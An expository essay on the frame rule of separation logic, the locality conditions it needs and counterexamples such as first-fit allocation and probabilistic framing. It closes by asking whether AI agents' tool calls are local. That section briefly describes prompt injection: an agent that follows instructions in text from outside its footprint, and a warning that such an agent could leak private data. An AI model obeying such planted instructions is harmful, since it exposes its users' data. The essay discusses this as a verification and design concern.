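# The locality assumption behind the frame rule of separation logic, and whether the actions of AI agents satisfy it

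## The frame rule and the locality it assumes

Separation logic is a method for proving that computer programs meet their specifications. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and several colleagues developed it around 2000 for programs that rearrange data in memory. Its central inference, the frame rule, extends a proof about a small piece of memory to a program that uses much more, because everything outside the small piece provably stays unchanged. The rule holds only for commands that act locally in a precisely defined sense, as most memory commands do. It is much less settled whether robot arm movements, network changes and the actions of AI agents are local in this sense. Without something like the frame rule, stating what an agent may change requires describing the whole world around it. Far-reaching effects might make such modular specifications impossible, or they might only make them approximate,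 conditional or laborious.

### The frame problem

The frame rule takes its name from the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in formal logic that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation with the person at the other end. To complete the proof, they had to add a hypothesis that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They observed that with n actions and m changeable facts, one might have to write down mn such conditions.

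The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example. Suppose that painting an object gives it a new colour, that moving it gives it a new position, and that a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden. It follows deductively that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither premise rules out that moving an object also changes its colour. One can add a "frame axiom" stating that moving preserves colour, another stating that painting preserves position, and so on for almost every pair of an action and a property.

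People seem to rely instead on a default called the common sense law of inertia, which says to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The exceptions are open-ended (someone may move the object into a pot of paint), and classical logic cannot express such a default because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers built new logics that can express it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is now more or less solved.

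A harder class of exceptions is effects that the action's description leaves out. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher 1997) gives an example in which flipping a switch turns off a lamp and someone runs into a chair in the dark. The chair falls into a television set, which implodes and activates the fire alarm. Such indirect effects, which follow from how the world works, are called ramifications.

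Thielscher's example is a circuit with a battery, two switches and a bulb that is on exactly when both switches are on (sw1 ∧ sw2 ≡ light). If the second switch is on and someone turns on the first, the bulb should light up. But the formula would also hold if the bulb stayed dark and the second switch turned off, so a logician has to add information about which change causes which. The alternative is to write every combination of effects into the description of the action. If the first switch serves n circuits, each with another switch and a bulb, that takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws for that one switch by his count, or 2,048 for ten circuits.

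### Triples, heaps and the separating conjunction

Program verification ran into the same problem. Its basic formula is the Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. His reading, as given in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019), is that if P is true before the program C starts, Q will be true on its completion. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. The triple leaves open anything that Q omits. So when Foley and Hoare specified the sorting program Quicksort in 1971, they stated both that it would sort elements m to n of an array and that it would leave the elements below m and above n untouched.

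That burden is small for one array, but it grows with the heap, the part of memory that a program reaches through addresses. A heap is a finite map from addresses to values. Since a cell can hold the address of another cell, two different routes through a data structure may lead to the same cell, and the program text need not show that they do.

Hongseok Yang and Peter O'Hearn's 2002 analysis of the frame rule illustrates the difficulty with a procedure called CopyTree. The precondition is that there is a tree in memory at p, and the postcondition is that the same tree is at p and a copy is at q. Suppose a cell outside the tree, at address 40, holds 7. On Hoare's reading, a procedure that copies the tree correctly but also wipes cell 40 satisfies the specification. This is a problem even when proving CopyTree itself, because CopyTree copies the left subtree by calling itself, and the specification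 doesn't guarantee that the right subtree is still intact when that call returns.

Separation logic closes the gap with a new connective, which Reynolds calls the separating conjunction in *Separation Logic*. P * Q is true of a heap if the heap splits into two disjoint parts, one satisfying P and the other Q. For example, x ↦ 5 describes a heap that consists of a single cell at address x containing 5, so (x ↦ 5) * (y ↦ 5) describes a heap of two different cells. With ordinary conjunction, both assertions would describe the same one-cell heap, so x and y would have to be the same address.

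The frame rule, which Reynolds credits to O'Hearn, is this inference:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}.

Here R is any assertion about a separate part of the state. That part is the frame. The footprint of the command is what remains: the resources it needs in order to run safely, including those it only reads. For CopyTree, one proves once that

{tree(p)} CopyTree(p, q) {tree(p) * tree(q)}

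and then adds (40 ↦ 7) on both sides whenever a larger program happens to have such a cell. The right subtree goes into R in the same way while the procedure copies the left one. As *Uniqueness is Separation* (2026) describes the gain, one verifies the program for a store that contains nothing except what the precondition describes, and may then use it in a larger store, whose unrelated parts neither affect the program nor change because of it. (Textbook versions of the rule carry a side condition about program variables. It disappears if one treats variables as resources too.)

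The frame rule is a stricter answer to the frame problem than the law of inertia. Inertia is a default, so a reasoner who learns of the pot of paint withdraws the conclusion. The frame rule has no exceptions, but this guarantee requires a restriction on the commands.

### Why a triple has to exclude faults

The frame rule would be unsound under Hoare's reading of triples, because the CopyTree that wipes cell 40 satisfies the premise and violates the conclusion. Triples in separation logic are therefore fault-avoiding. A fault is the error that results when a command accesses a resource it does not have, such as an address with no cell. {P} C {Q} is true only if, from any state that satisfies P, no run of C faults and every run that ends does so in a state that satisfies Q. A run that never ends does not make the triple false.

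The change looks technical, but the frame rule depends on it. Suppose the triple

{x ↦ 5} C {x ↦ 6}

is true. Could C also have overwritten some other existing cell y? Start C in a heap that contains only x. That heap satisfies the precondition. If C now reaches for y, it faults, since there is no y, and the triple is false after all. So C does not touch y. From a statement that mentions x alone, one has learned something about every other cell in memory. A precondition, on this reading, has to list everything the command will use, apart from cells that it allocates for itself. One side effect is that {true} C {true}, which is trivial in Hoare's own logic, becomes a strong claim, namely that C faults in no heap whatever, the empty heap included.

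Testing C in a small heap supports a conclusion about a large one only if C does the same thing in both. A command that checks whether y exists, and writes to it only if it does, would pass the test in the small heap but still change y in the large one. The frame rule needs the locality assumption to exclude such commands.

### Safety monotonicity, the frame property and local action

Yang and O'Hearn stated the exclusion as two conditions. *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic* (Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang, 2007) restates them for any kind of state that can be split and recombined. Let σ₀ • σ₁ be the state formed by joining two separate parts, σ₀ and σ₁, and let R be the relation that pairs each starting state with every outcome a command allows from it, either a final state or a fault.

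Safety monotonicity: a command that cannot fault in a small state cannot fault in a larger one.

If (σ, fault) ∉ R and σ is part of σ′, then (σ′, fault) ∉ R.

The frame property: every result in a larger state is a result in the small state with the extra part unchanged.

If (σ₀, fault) ∉ R and (σ₀ • σ₁, σ′) ∈ R, then there is a σ₀′ such that σ′ = σ₀′ • σ₁ and (σ₀, σ₀′) ∈ R.

In separation logic, "safe" means only that a command does not fault. A command that erases the only copy of a thesis is therefore safe if it owns the cells that store the thesis.

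Calcagno and colleagues found the frame property clumsy and folded both conditions into one. They describe an action as a function f from a starting state to the set of its possible final states, or, if the action may fault there, to a special value ⊤. An action is local if, for all separate σ₁ and σ₂,

f(σ₁ • σ₂) ⊑ f(σ₁) * {σ₂}.

The sign ⊑ means "is a subset of", with ⊤ above every set, and ⊤ joined to anything is still ⊤. If the action may fault on σ₁ alone, the right side is ⊤ and the condition imposes no constraint, which is correct because σ₁ does not contain the footprint. If the action cannot fault on σ₁, the right side is an ordinary set of states, so the left side cannot be ⊤. This property is called safety monotonicity. Each final state on the left must also consist of a result from σ₁ with σ₂ attached unchanged, which is the frame property. The condition uses ⊑ instead of = because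 a larger state may leave the action fewer options. For example, an allocator cannot allocate an address that the frame already occupies.

The frame rule is sound for an action if and only if the action satisfies both conditions. If it does, a state in P * R splits into σ₁ in P and σ₂ in R, the premise puts f(σ₁) inside Q, and locality puts the outcome inside Q * R. Conversely, if the rule is sound, we can apply it with σ₁ as the whole precondition, f(σ₁) as the postcondition and σ₂ as the frame, and the resulting triple is the locality condition. Any class of actions for which the frame rule is sound must therefore satisfy both conditions, whatever kind of actions they are.

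Either condition can fail while the other holds. Calcagno and colleagues give the example of a function that sets every existing cell to 0. It never faults, so safety monotonicity holds. But if a second cell is added to a one-cell heap, the function sets that cell to 0 too, which the frame property forbids.

Their Petri nets can illustrate the opposite failure. A Petri net is a diagram of places that hold tokens and transitions that move tokens between them. Suppose each place has room for one token, a transition moves a token from a to b, and the state is just the set of places that have a token. The transition works in the state {a} but not in {a, b}, because b is already full. If we count that as a fault, adding to the state has made a safe action unsafe.

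Calcagno and colleagues make every transition local by describing the same net with a map that marks each place as full or empty. The emptiness of b then becomes a resource that the transition must own before it can run. The net itself has not changed, so whether an action is local depends on how the state is divided as well as on the action.

The general theory places few requirements on how a state is divided. Joining must be commutative and associative, there must be an empty state, and if joining σ to either of two states gives the same result, those two states must be equal. Joining may be undefined for some pairs, such as heaps that overlap. Calcagno and colleagues call such a structure a separation algebra. The parts need not be disjoint in the everyday sense. In one of their examples, each cell carries a permission, a fraction between 0 and 1, and two parts of the state may each hold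 half of the permission for the same cell if they agree on its value. Separation logic uses such permissions to allow shared reading.

A program that runs local actions in sequence, chooses between them or repeats them is also local, so a verifier has to check locality only for the primitive commands. The same check supports a rule for concurrency. If {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂} are true, so is {P₁ * P₂} C₁ ‖ C₂ {Q₁ * Q₂}, where the two commands run side by side on separate resources. *Outcome Separation Logic* (2023) extends the approach to programs with other kinds of effect. Framing there is also sound if all program actions are local, and most of them are, though memory allocation needs care.

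In the circuit with two switches, the ramification appears as a failure of the frame property. Suppose that toggling the first switch runs safely on a state containing only that switch. Then {sw1 is off} toggle {sw1 is on} is true, and the frame rule adds "the light is off" to both sides, but the conclusion is false whenever the second switch is on. Adding the second switch and the bulb to the footprint restores the property, because toggling then counts as a fault in any state that lacks them. This makes the action local but its specification longer. With n circuits on the switch, the footprint has 2n + 1 components, and whoever writes the specification has to know about all of them.

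### When the command ends, and afterwards

In Hoare's reading, the postcondition describes the state when the program completes. The frame rule therefore guarantees only that the frame is unchanged when the command ends.

With an ordinary sequential program one can forget the qualification. Between two commands the heap just sits there, so whatever was true of a cell at the end of one command is true at the start of the next. Add a second process and the two things come apart. Suppose a program writes 1 into a cell that serves as a flag, and a cleaning process that looks at the flag every minute deletes a certain file when it finds a 1 there. At the moment the write ends, the file is intact. The triple

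{flag ↦ 0 * file} write {flag ↦ 1 * file}

is true, and the frame rule is right to deliver it. A minute later the file is gone. The write caused the deletion, in any sense of "cause" that an engineer would care about, and no rule has broken down, because the deletion is an effect of the cleaning process and belongs in the specification of that process.

Separation logic can include the other process in the proof. Its concurrency rule doesn't apply here, because it requires the two processes to work on separate resources, and both use the flag. For shared resources, the logic adds locks, each with an assertion that must be true whenever no process holds the lock. But the prover has to know that the cleaning process exists and have a specification of it. The frame rule is attractive because it requires no such knowledge about the frame.

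Thielscher faced a related question when deciding whether the falling chair is part of flicking the switch. He informally advises letting a single step cover everything that happens until someone could intervene by acting again. The lamp going out is then an effect of the flick, while the chair hitting the television may belong to the next step, because somebody could have caught the chair. The advice is sensible, but it leaves some choice about how long a step lasts, and that choice can determine whether an action counts as local. If the step is short enough, almost any action does, because its consequences have not happened yet. A claim that an action leaves the rest of the world unchanged is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a time period.

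### Local action outside computer memory

Yang and O'Hearn identified what makes the frame rule sound for programs that work on a heap. They did not claim that their assumptions hold for all reasoning about action, and they closed by proposing that someone try the idea of local action in artificial intelligence, where the frame problem arose.

One such attempt is *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020), which presents a logic for automated planning with Hoare triples and a frame rule. Its example is the blocks world, in which a robot hand picks up block a from a table and sets it on block b. A state is a collection of simple facts, each with a plus or a minus sign, and the precondition for picking up a block is that the hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of it. Facts about other blocks go into the frame. The paper gives a machine-checked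 proof that the logic is sound with respect to the standard semantics of planning languages.

In such languages, however, an action by definition changes only what its description lists. The proof shows that the logic fits the planner's model, but not that a real hand will avoid knocking over block b on the way. More recent work has applied the logic to models closer to physical things. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026), for example, treats the workspace of a machine tool as a heap whose addresses are points in space.

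AI agents raise the issue in its widest form. The OECD describes an AI agent as a partly autonomous system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to pursue particular goals, using tools where needed. In the agents considered here, a large language model produces text that can include a tool call, which is a structured request to read or change something outside the model, such as one to query a database, delete a file or send a message. Surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that an agent's reasoning takes external effect only through its tool calls. The tool call is therefore the natural counterpart of a memory command. If every tool were a local action, every sequence of calls the model might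 choose would also be a local action, however unpredictable the model.

An agent can violate the frame property by reading outside its footprint, even if it never writes there. For example, an agent whose footprint is supposed to be one folder might check for a message stored elsewhere and follow any instructions in it. Its results then depend on the frame, because with the message present it can end in states that it could not have reached with the folder alone. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) excludes this by defining an agent as a function that sees only the slice of the state belonging to its role. A tool that read a field outside that slice would violate the definition. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) sketches a separation logic for agents in which each action's certificate covers only the resources that the action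 reads and writes, and frame rules fit the certificate into a larger context. For tool calls that run in parallel, each branch declares which changes by others it tolerates and what it guarantees in return. That part is so far a specification without a machine-checked proof.

Tools in current use come with much less. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which a server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The builder of a tool may add annotations about its effects. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, lists four: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with an open world of outside entities. A tool without annotations counts as the worst case on all four. The annotations are a declared footprint, stated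 by the tool's builder rather than proved from the tool's behaviour. They are also very coarse, since four yes-or-no answers do not name a single resource. A server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so the annotations are what the post calls a hint, whereas the frame rule needs a contract. For a guarantee, the post recommends network controls or sandboxing.

A warning in the same post concerns harm more than locality. An agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out is open to data theft, because the model may follow instructions in a stranger's text. Whether a tool that searches e-mail is dangerous therefore depends on the other tools in the session. Each tool's action might well be local, in which case an owner could work out which resources a sequence of calls can touch, but would still have to judge whether to let one agent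 touch all of them.

To carry the frame rule from memory to some other kind of action, one needs answers to three questions.

1. How does the state divide into parts? For a heap the addresses settle it. Elsewhere somebody has to choose, and the Petri net shows that the choice can decide the result. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed the point to absurdity: call every particle in the universe a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on, and whoever flips its switch changes an astronomical number of things. No one would divide the state that way, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it is hard to name the principle that forbids it.

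2. Does an action that is safe on its own part stay safe in a larger state? This is safety monotonicity. It fails where something added to the surroundings can make a previously sound action break down, as the extra token did.

3. Does the rest of the state stay unchanged, and until when? This is the frame property with a time attached. A tool call may leave everything outside its footprint exactly as it was at the moment it returns, and an hour later other programs, or people, may have changed a great deal in response.

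## Memory commands, for which locality is proved

Separation logic began with commands that act on memory, and for them the three questions have exact answers. Addresses divide the state, and a short argument for each command answers the other two questions. These arguments depend on details that look incidental. For instance, just changing how a program picks the address of a new cell can make the frame rule unsound.

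### Write, read, dispose and allocate

A state here consists of memory cells and program variables. Raza and Gardner (2009), in *Footprints in Local Reasoning*, treat the two alike. Two states that contain the same cell or variable cannot be joined, and a command faults if it needs a cell or variable that the state lacks.

For each command, we take a state σ₁ in which it cannot fault, join a separate state σ₂ to σ₁, and check safety monotonicity and the frame property.

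The write command [a] := 3 stores 3 in cell a and faults if there is no such cell. If it cannot fault in σ₁, then cell a is in σ₁ and therefore also in σ₁ • σ₂, which gives safety monotonicity. Since σ₁ and σ₂ have no address in common, cell a is not in σ₂, and the write does not change σ₂. The stored value does not depend on σ₂ either, so the command would have made the same change to σ₁ by itself.

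The read command y := [a] copies the content of cell a into the variable y. It changes no cell, so the only part of the frame property that needs an argument is that y receives the same value in the large state as in the small one. This holds because joining two states does not alter the contents of either.

The argument for dispose(a), which removes cell a from the heap, is the same as for the write, and the result is σ₁ without cell a, joined to σ₂. Disposal causes trouble later because it leaves no record of the removed cell. Afterwards the small state can join with states that contain a cell a, which was impossible before.

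The allocation command y := cons(7) creates a cell containing 7 at some unused address and puts that address in y. There are infinitely many addresses and only finitely many cells, so an unused address always exists. Suppose the command picks address l when run on σ₁ • σ₂. Then l is also unused in σ₁, so the command could have picked l when run on σ₁ alone. The result is σ₁ with the new cell, joined to σ₂, as the frame property requires.

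The proof of the frame rule uses safety monotonicity to show that a command started in a state satisfying P * R does not fault. If the command terminates, the proof uses the frame property to trace the result back to a run from the part of the state that satisfies P, and the premise applies to that run.

### An allocator that takes the lowest free address

The argument for allocation used the fact that the command may pick any unused address. Actual allocators follow some fixed procedure. Let addresses start at 0, and suppose the allocator always takes the lowest one that is unused, a policy known as first fit. Writing emp for the empty heap, the triple

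{emp} x := cons(7) {x = 0 ∧ 0 ↦ 7}

is then true. Now add a frame in which cell 0 holds 5. The frame rule gives

{0 ↦ 5} x := cons(7) {(x = 0 ∧ 0 ↦ 7) * 0 ↦ 5}.

The postcondition requires two disjoint pieces of heap that both contain cell 0, so no heap satisfies it. A triple with such a postcondition is true only if the command never ends. This command ends normally, with x = 1 and 7 in cell 1, so the frame rule has led from a true premise to a false conclusion.

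The allocator does not fault or change the frame, since cell 0 still holds 5, but the address it chose depended on the frame. In the larger state it produces [1 ↦ 7] joined to [0 ↦ 5], which violates the frame property because first fit cannot produce [1 ↦ 7] from an empty heap.

The usual remedy, which *Outcome Separation Logic* attributes to Yang and O'Hearn, is to make allocation nondeterministic. If the command may return any unused address, the strongest true postcondition for the empty heap is that x is 0 or 1 or 2 and so on, and the cell at x holds 7. This postcondition remains true whatever cells the frame contains.

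Calcagno and colleagues prove that if f ⊑ g, meaning that every outcome of f is also an outcome of g, then every triple that is true of g is also true of f. First fit always returns an unused address, so its outcomes are among those of the nondeterministic allocator. One can therefore carry out the whole proof for the nondeterministic allocator, frame rule included, and then run the program with first fit. The only loss is that one can no longer prove which address is allocated. An action that is not local can thus have a modular specification, provided that the specification leaves open whatever depends on the surroundings.

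The remedy is enough for statements about what must happen, but not for statements about what can happen, which *Outcome Separation Logic* also covers. From the empty heap, x = 1 is a possible outcome of nondeterministic allocation. If the frame has a cell that may be at address 1, this outcome may no longer be possible, so the frame rule fails again. A logic for programs with other effects, such as randomness, also cannot assume that nondeterminism is available. *Outcome Separation Logic* therefore changes the meaning of a triple to require that it hold for every way of allocating memory. The claim that x = 1 is possible is then false even before the frame is added, since some allocators never return address 1.

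*Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (2026) also changes what a triple means. Its appendix describes the frame rule as typically among the hardest rules to prove sound. The logic makes this proof easier by including all admissible frames in the definition of a valid triple, but one must then prove that the basic triple for each command holds under every admissible frame. Under such a definition, the first-fit triple with x = 0 is false, while the triple that does not specify the address is true.

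### Four more commands that break the rule

Some languages let a program trap a memory fault, so that touching a missing cell sends the run to another instruction instead of ending it. Such a language allows a command t := exists(40), which tries to read cell 40 and sets t to 1 if the read succeeds and to 0 if it fails. The command never faults. From the empty heap it ends with t = 0, so by the frame rule it should also end with t = 0 when the frame contains cell 40, but it ends with t = 1. The frame property fails even though the command leaves the heap unchanged, because the result depends on a cell outside the footprint. Fault-avoiding triples therefore work only if a program cannot recover from a fault, since recovery lets it act on the absence of a cell.

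Another command, C, does nothing if at most three cells are active and faults if there are more. It never changes anything, so it satisfies the frame property. But safety monotonicity fails, because {emp} C {emp} is true and framing on four cells gives a false triple, since C then faults. Software with a fixed size limit can behave this way, as the network company Cloudflare found in November 2025. Real memory is finite too, so every real allocator has a limit. In the C language, the function malloc handles this limit by returning either a valid address or a null value. If its specification allows both results in every state, the specification covers a full memory, and adding cells to the frame no longer falsifies it.

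The crudest violation of locality is a command, here called zero, that sets every existing cell to 0 and so overwrites the frame. Calcagno and colleagues say that programmers typically cannot define such a function in C or Java.

In a Petri net whose places hold at most one token, the frame rule gives an impossible postcondition, as it does for first fit. A transition t moves a token from a to b, so {a} t {b} is true. Framing on a token in b gives {a * b} t {b * b}, whose postcondition requires two tokens in b. Because b is already full, t is blocked. The triple is false if blocking counts as a fault, and vacuously true if blocking counts as having no outcome, since no run finishes. In a net without the capacity limit, b * b describes two tokens in b, which is allowed, and every transition is local.

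### Recording what is absent

The existence test and the Petri net fail to be local for the same reason. If a heap lacks cell 40, the cell may be unused, or it may be in the frame, which is the rest of a larger heap. The state is the same in both cases, but the existence test behaves differently.

One repair is to redefine the state so that it distinguishes them, as the Petri net's state does when each place is marked full or empty. The heap can be repaired in the same way by letting an address carry either a value or a mark that it is unallocated. The test exists(40) then faults in a state that has neither for address 40. If the address is marked unallocated, the test gives t = 0, and no consistent frame can contain a cell 40.

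Incorrectness separation logic, a variant for proving that bugs are real, needed a similar mark for a different reason. Its triples run in the opposite direction. [P] C [ok: Q] means that C can reach every state in Q from some state in P and end normally. Lee and Nakazawa (2025), in *Incorrectness Separation Logic with Arrays and Pointer Arithmetic*, give the standard example of how framing then fails. The triple

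[x ↦ −] free(x) [ok: emp]

is true, where x ↦ − describes a single cell at x with any content. Framing on another x ↦ − gives

[x ↦ − * x ↦ −] free(x) [ok: emp * x ↦ −].

No state satisfies the precondition, but ordinary heaps satisfy the postcondition. The triple is therefore false, because it means that free(x) can reach those heaps from a state that satisfies the precondition. The same inference is harmless in ordinary separation logic, where triples have the opposite direction, so one with an impossible precondition is trivially true.

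Framing fails here because disposal, as noted above, leaves no trace of the freed cell. Framing becomes sound again with the assertion x ↛, which means that x was once part of the heap and that the program has since deallocated it. This assertion takes up the address x just as a live cell does, so x ↛ * x ↦ − is impossible, and a reversed triple whose postcondition is impossible is trivially true. The drawback is that the state has to keep a record of deallocated cells.

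### Enlarging the footprint

A footprint can also be too small even when every triple is true. Raza and Gardner discuss a program that allocates a cell, stores its address in x and immediately disposes of the cell. The program runs safely in the empty heap and leaves it empty. By the frame rule, if the heap starts with a cell at address l, that cell is still there afterwards. But x ≠ l also holds at the end, because the cell at l was occupied when the program allocated its own, and this does not follow from the triple for the empty heap.

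O'Hearn had expected the smallest states in which a program is safe to be enough to specify it completely, but Yang discovered that they are not. Raza and Gardner therefore adopt a stricter definition of a footprint. Under locality, a program's behavior on the smaller states within a given state limits its possible results on that state. The state is a footprint if the program's actual results are fewer than this limit allows, because the smaller states then don't fully determine them. For the program above, the empty heap and every one-cell heap are footprints.

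They give allocation a larger footprint by adding to the state a set F of every free address in the whole heap. A command that allocates or disposes must own F, while reads and writes need not. Adding cells to the frame does not change F, because F already describes the whole heap, and the frame may contain only cells whose addresses are outside F. In this model, the only footprints of any program built from the four commands are its smallest safe states.

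The same device makes first fit local, without any appeal to nondeterminism. Leaving variables out of the precondition, its specification becomes

{F} x := cons(7) {x = min F ∧ (min F ↦ 7 * F \ {min F})},

where min F is the lowest free address and F \ {min F} is the set that remains. If the frame contains cell 0, then 0 is not in F, the allocator returns some other address, and the contradiction is gone. A global count of active cells would do the same for the command with the three-cell limit.

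A state contains at most one F, and two commands cannot own it at the same time, so the concurrency rule no longer covers two processes that each allocate a cell. They would have to share F under a lock. The nondeterministic allocator does not require this, because its specification contains less information.

### A rule for known frames

An enlarged footprint may be very large. In *Context-Aware Separation Logic*, Meyer, Wies and Wolff (2023) trace this to the locality condition. If a command run on a state s might affect anything one could add to s, the semantics has to treat the command as faulting on s, or the frame rule would be unsound. One then cannot reason about s alone. The condition is this strict because the frame rule has to hold for every possible frame. A weaker condition is enough if one knows in advance which frame to add.

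Their triples have an extra component, the context: c | {P} C {Q} means that {P * c} C {Q * c} is true. To put c into the context, one does not have to show that C leaves that part of the state unchanged. It is enough that c is still true afterwards. In the notation used earlier for actions, their condition is

f(P * c) ⊑ f_c(P) * c,

for every P, where f_c is the simplified description of the command that one uses while c is in the context.

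The command that sets every cell to 0 shows the difference. It does not preserve b ↦ 2, but it does preserve b ↦ −, the assertion that cell b exists and holds something. So

b ↦ − | {a ↦ 2} zero {a ↦ 0}

is true, and one can reason about cell a alone. Similarly, if a command with the three-cell limit starts with one cell of its own, it tolerates any context of at most two cells. In both cases the conclusion about the rest of the state is weaker, or covers fewer states, than the frame rule's would be.

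The paper's main application is to search trees. In a binary search tree, smaller keys are to the left of each node and larger keys to the right. To delete the key 4 from a node in the middle, the program copies the next larger key, say 6, into that node and unlinks the node that 6 came from. This involves three nodes. But the correctness proof labels every node with the set of keys for which a search might pass through it, and replacing 4 by 6 changes these labels along paths of any length. The labels gain the interval from 4 up to 6 in the left subtree and lose it in the right subtree. In ordinary separation logic, the footprint includes every node whose label changes.

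For the nodes that the program does not write to, the proof needs only the fact that each key is where a search for it would end. The deletion keeps this true, so those nodes can go into the context even though their labels change. Meyer and colleagues used this method to verify three highly concurrent search trees for which no formal proof had existed.

The labels exist only in the proof, not in the computer's memory. So whether the deletion's footprint is small or unbounded depends on which properties we choose to describe, much as Fodor's refrigerator affects every particle once "fridgeon" counts as a property. Unlike fridgeons, though, the labels are useful, because they let us check the whole tree one node at a time.

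One general way to find a suitable context is to start from the frame's current state and add every state that the commands in question could turn it into. Meyer and colleagues do this for a registry of pending searches, in which a single insertion may change every entry. The resulting set is invariant by construction, but it can be so large that knowing a state belongs to it tells us little. Constructing the set also requires knowing in advance which commands will run, whereas the frame rule does not require this.

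### How small a footprint can be

Taken to its limit, enlarging the footprint makes every action local. Call a state whole if only the empty state can join it. Let f be any action at all, and let g do what f does in whole states and fault in all others. To check the locality condition

g(σ₁ • σ₂) ⊑ g(σ₁) * {σ₂},

suppose first that σ₁ is not whole. Then g faults on it, and the condition imposes nothing. If σ₁ is whole, σ₂ can only be the empty state, and the condition reduces to g(σ₁) ⊑ g(σ₁). So g is local, whatever f does.

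The construction is useful only if whole states exist. An ordinary heap with infinitely many addresses always has room for another cell, so it is never whole, and g would fault on every such heap. A description of a finite Petri net is whole if it marks every place as full or empty. A heap in Raza and Gardner's model is also whole, apart from variables, if it contains the free set and every cell outside that set.

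An action's far-reaching effects therefore neither refute nor support modular reasoning, since some footprint is always large enough to contain them. If that footprint is the whole state, the only frame left is the empty one. The specification must then describe everything, which is the frame problem again, and nothing else can run alongside the action. In practice, the usefulness of modular reasoning depends on how small a footprint an action can have and how much detail the specification must give up to keep it small. A write to memory has a footprint of one cell out of billions, and its specification loses no detail.

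Whether an action is local depends on how the state is divided. Raza and Gardner illustrate this with integers as states. If states are joined by addition, adding 10 is local because it turns 3 into 13 and 3 + 4 into 17, which is 13 + 4, so the 4 is unchanged. Doubling is not local, because it turns 3 into 6 but 3 + 4 into 14, which is not 6 + 4. If states are joined by multiplication instead, doubling is local, since it turns 3 × 4 into 24, which is 6 × 4, but adding 10 is not. Someone free to choose the division can often make a particular action look local, but the same division has to work for all the other actions in the system.

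A small footprint must also be identifiable. Consider the specification

{a ↦ 1 ∨ b ↦ 2} C {emp},

which requires C to dispose of cell a or cell b, whichever it has. Calcagno and colleagues construct the most permissive local action that satisfies a given specification, and for this one it behaves strangely. In a heap with only one of the cells, it removes that cell. In a heap with both, it never ends. The reason is that the heap splits in two ways. If a is the part that C acts on, then b is the frame and must survive, so the result must be the heap containing just b. If b is the part that C acts on, the result must be the heap containing just a. No result satisfies both requirements, so no local action that meets the specification can finish. An instruction to delete whichever of two backups exists would run into the same contradiction when both exist. Calcagno and colleagues call an assertion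 precise if at most one part of any given state satisfies it, and a specification with a precise precondition avoids the ambiguity.

### Programs that make random choices

Researchers are still working out the soundness conditions for newer kinds of program. In probabilistic separation logic, P * Q means that P and Q hold in statistically independent parts of the state. For the frame rule to be sound there, the frame must keep its probability distribution and also remain independent of whatever the command computes.

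The original rule had three side conditions, including restrictions on which variables the program reads before writing and which it writes before reading. In *Safety, Relative Tightness and the Probabilistic Frame Rule*, Jereb and Simpson (2025) reduce these to the usual condition that the command must not modify the frame's variables. They do this by building safety into the triples, so that a triple is true only if the command cannot fault from any random state that satisfies the precondition.

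Their counterexample shows what would go wrong otherwise. The command X := X mod 2 replaces X by its remainder on division by 2, so that afterwards X is always 0 or 1. If faults did not matter, the triple

{true} X := X mod 2 {X = 0 ∨ X = 1}

would hold. Now frame on the assertion that Y is 0 or 1. Suppose that a single coin toss has set both variables, so that they are both 0 or both 1. This state satisfies the new precondition, because "true" mentions no variable and is therefore trivially independent of Y. The command then changes nothing, since X is already 0 or 1. But the new postcondition requires X and Y to be independent, and they are perfectly correlated. Every variable has kept its value, and the frame rule has still failed.

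Under the safety requirement, the premise of the inference is false, because the empty state satisfies "true" and the command faults there, having no X to read. The precondition therefore has to mention X, and the separating conjunction then excludes a Y that is correlated with X. From safety, Jereb and Simpson derive a property they call relative tightness, which means that the part of the final state relevant to the postcondition depends on the initial state only through the part relevant to the precondition. The frame rule follows from this property. They are optimistic that a practical proof system can build on the result, but do not yet have one. Verifications of cryptographic protocols from the earlier logic carry over, but so far only with that logic's restrictions on programs, and the rule Jereb and Simpson suggest for general loops is provisional.

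Framing is harder still when the program has an adversary. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) covers programs in which some choices are random and an adversary makes the others. Its first example is a cache that holds one of two pages. In each round the adversary requests a page, and if it is not in the cache, the program fetches it and then keeps one of the two at random. An adversary who sees the random choices can force a miss in every round. An oblivious adversary, who has to fix all the requests in advance, causes a miss with probability ½ each time, and n misses in a row with probability 1/2ⁿ. The proof frames the cached page around the adversary's choice to show that the two are independent.

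That use of the frame rule is sound, but a similar-looking one is not. Suppose the program sets x to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. If x = 0, the opponent chooses a value for y. In either case the opponent then chooses a value for z. The opponent takes its choices in order from a list written before the coin toss, and this list begins 1, 0. If x = 1, the choice of z uses the first entry, so z = 1. If x = 0, the choice of y uses the first entry and the choice of z uses the second, so z = 0. So z always equals x, even though the opponent never saw the coin. Framing x around the choice of z would yield the false conclusion that x and z are independent.

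Information about the coin reaches the opponent's choice through the number of list entries the program has used, which is not stored in any of its variables. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the use of the list as a resource. They also distinguish random values that remain private from values that may have leaked in this way, and their frame rule allows only assertions about the private ones. They first proved the rule sound on paper, then formalised the proofs in the proof assistant Lean with help from the AI system Claude Code.

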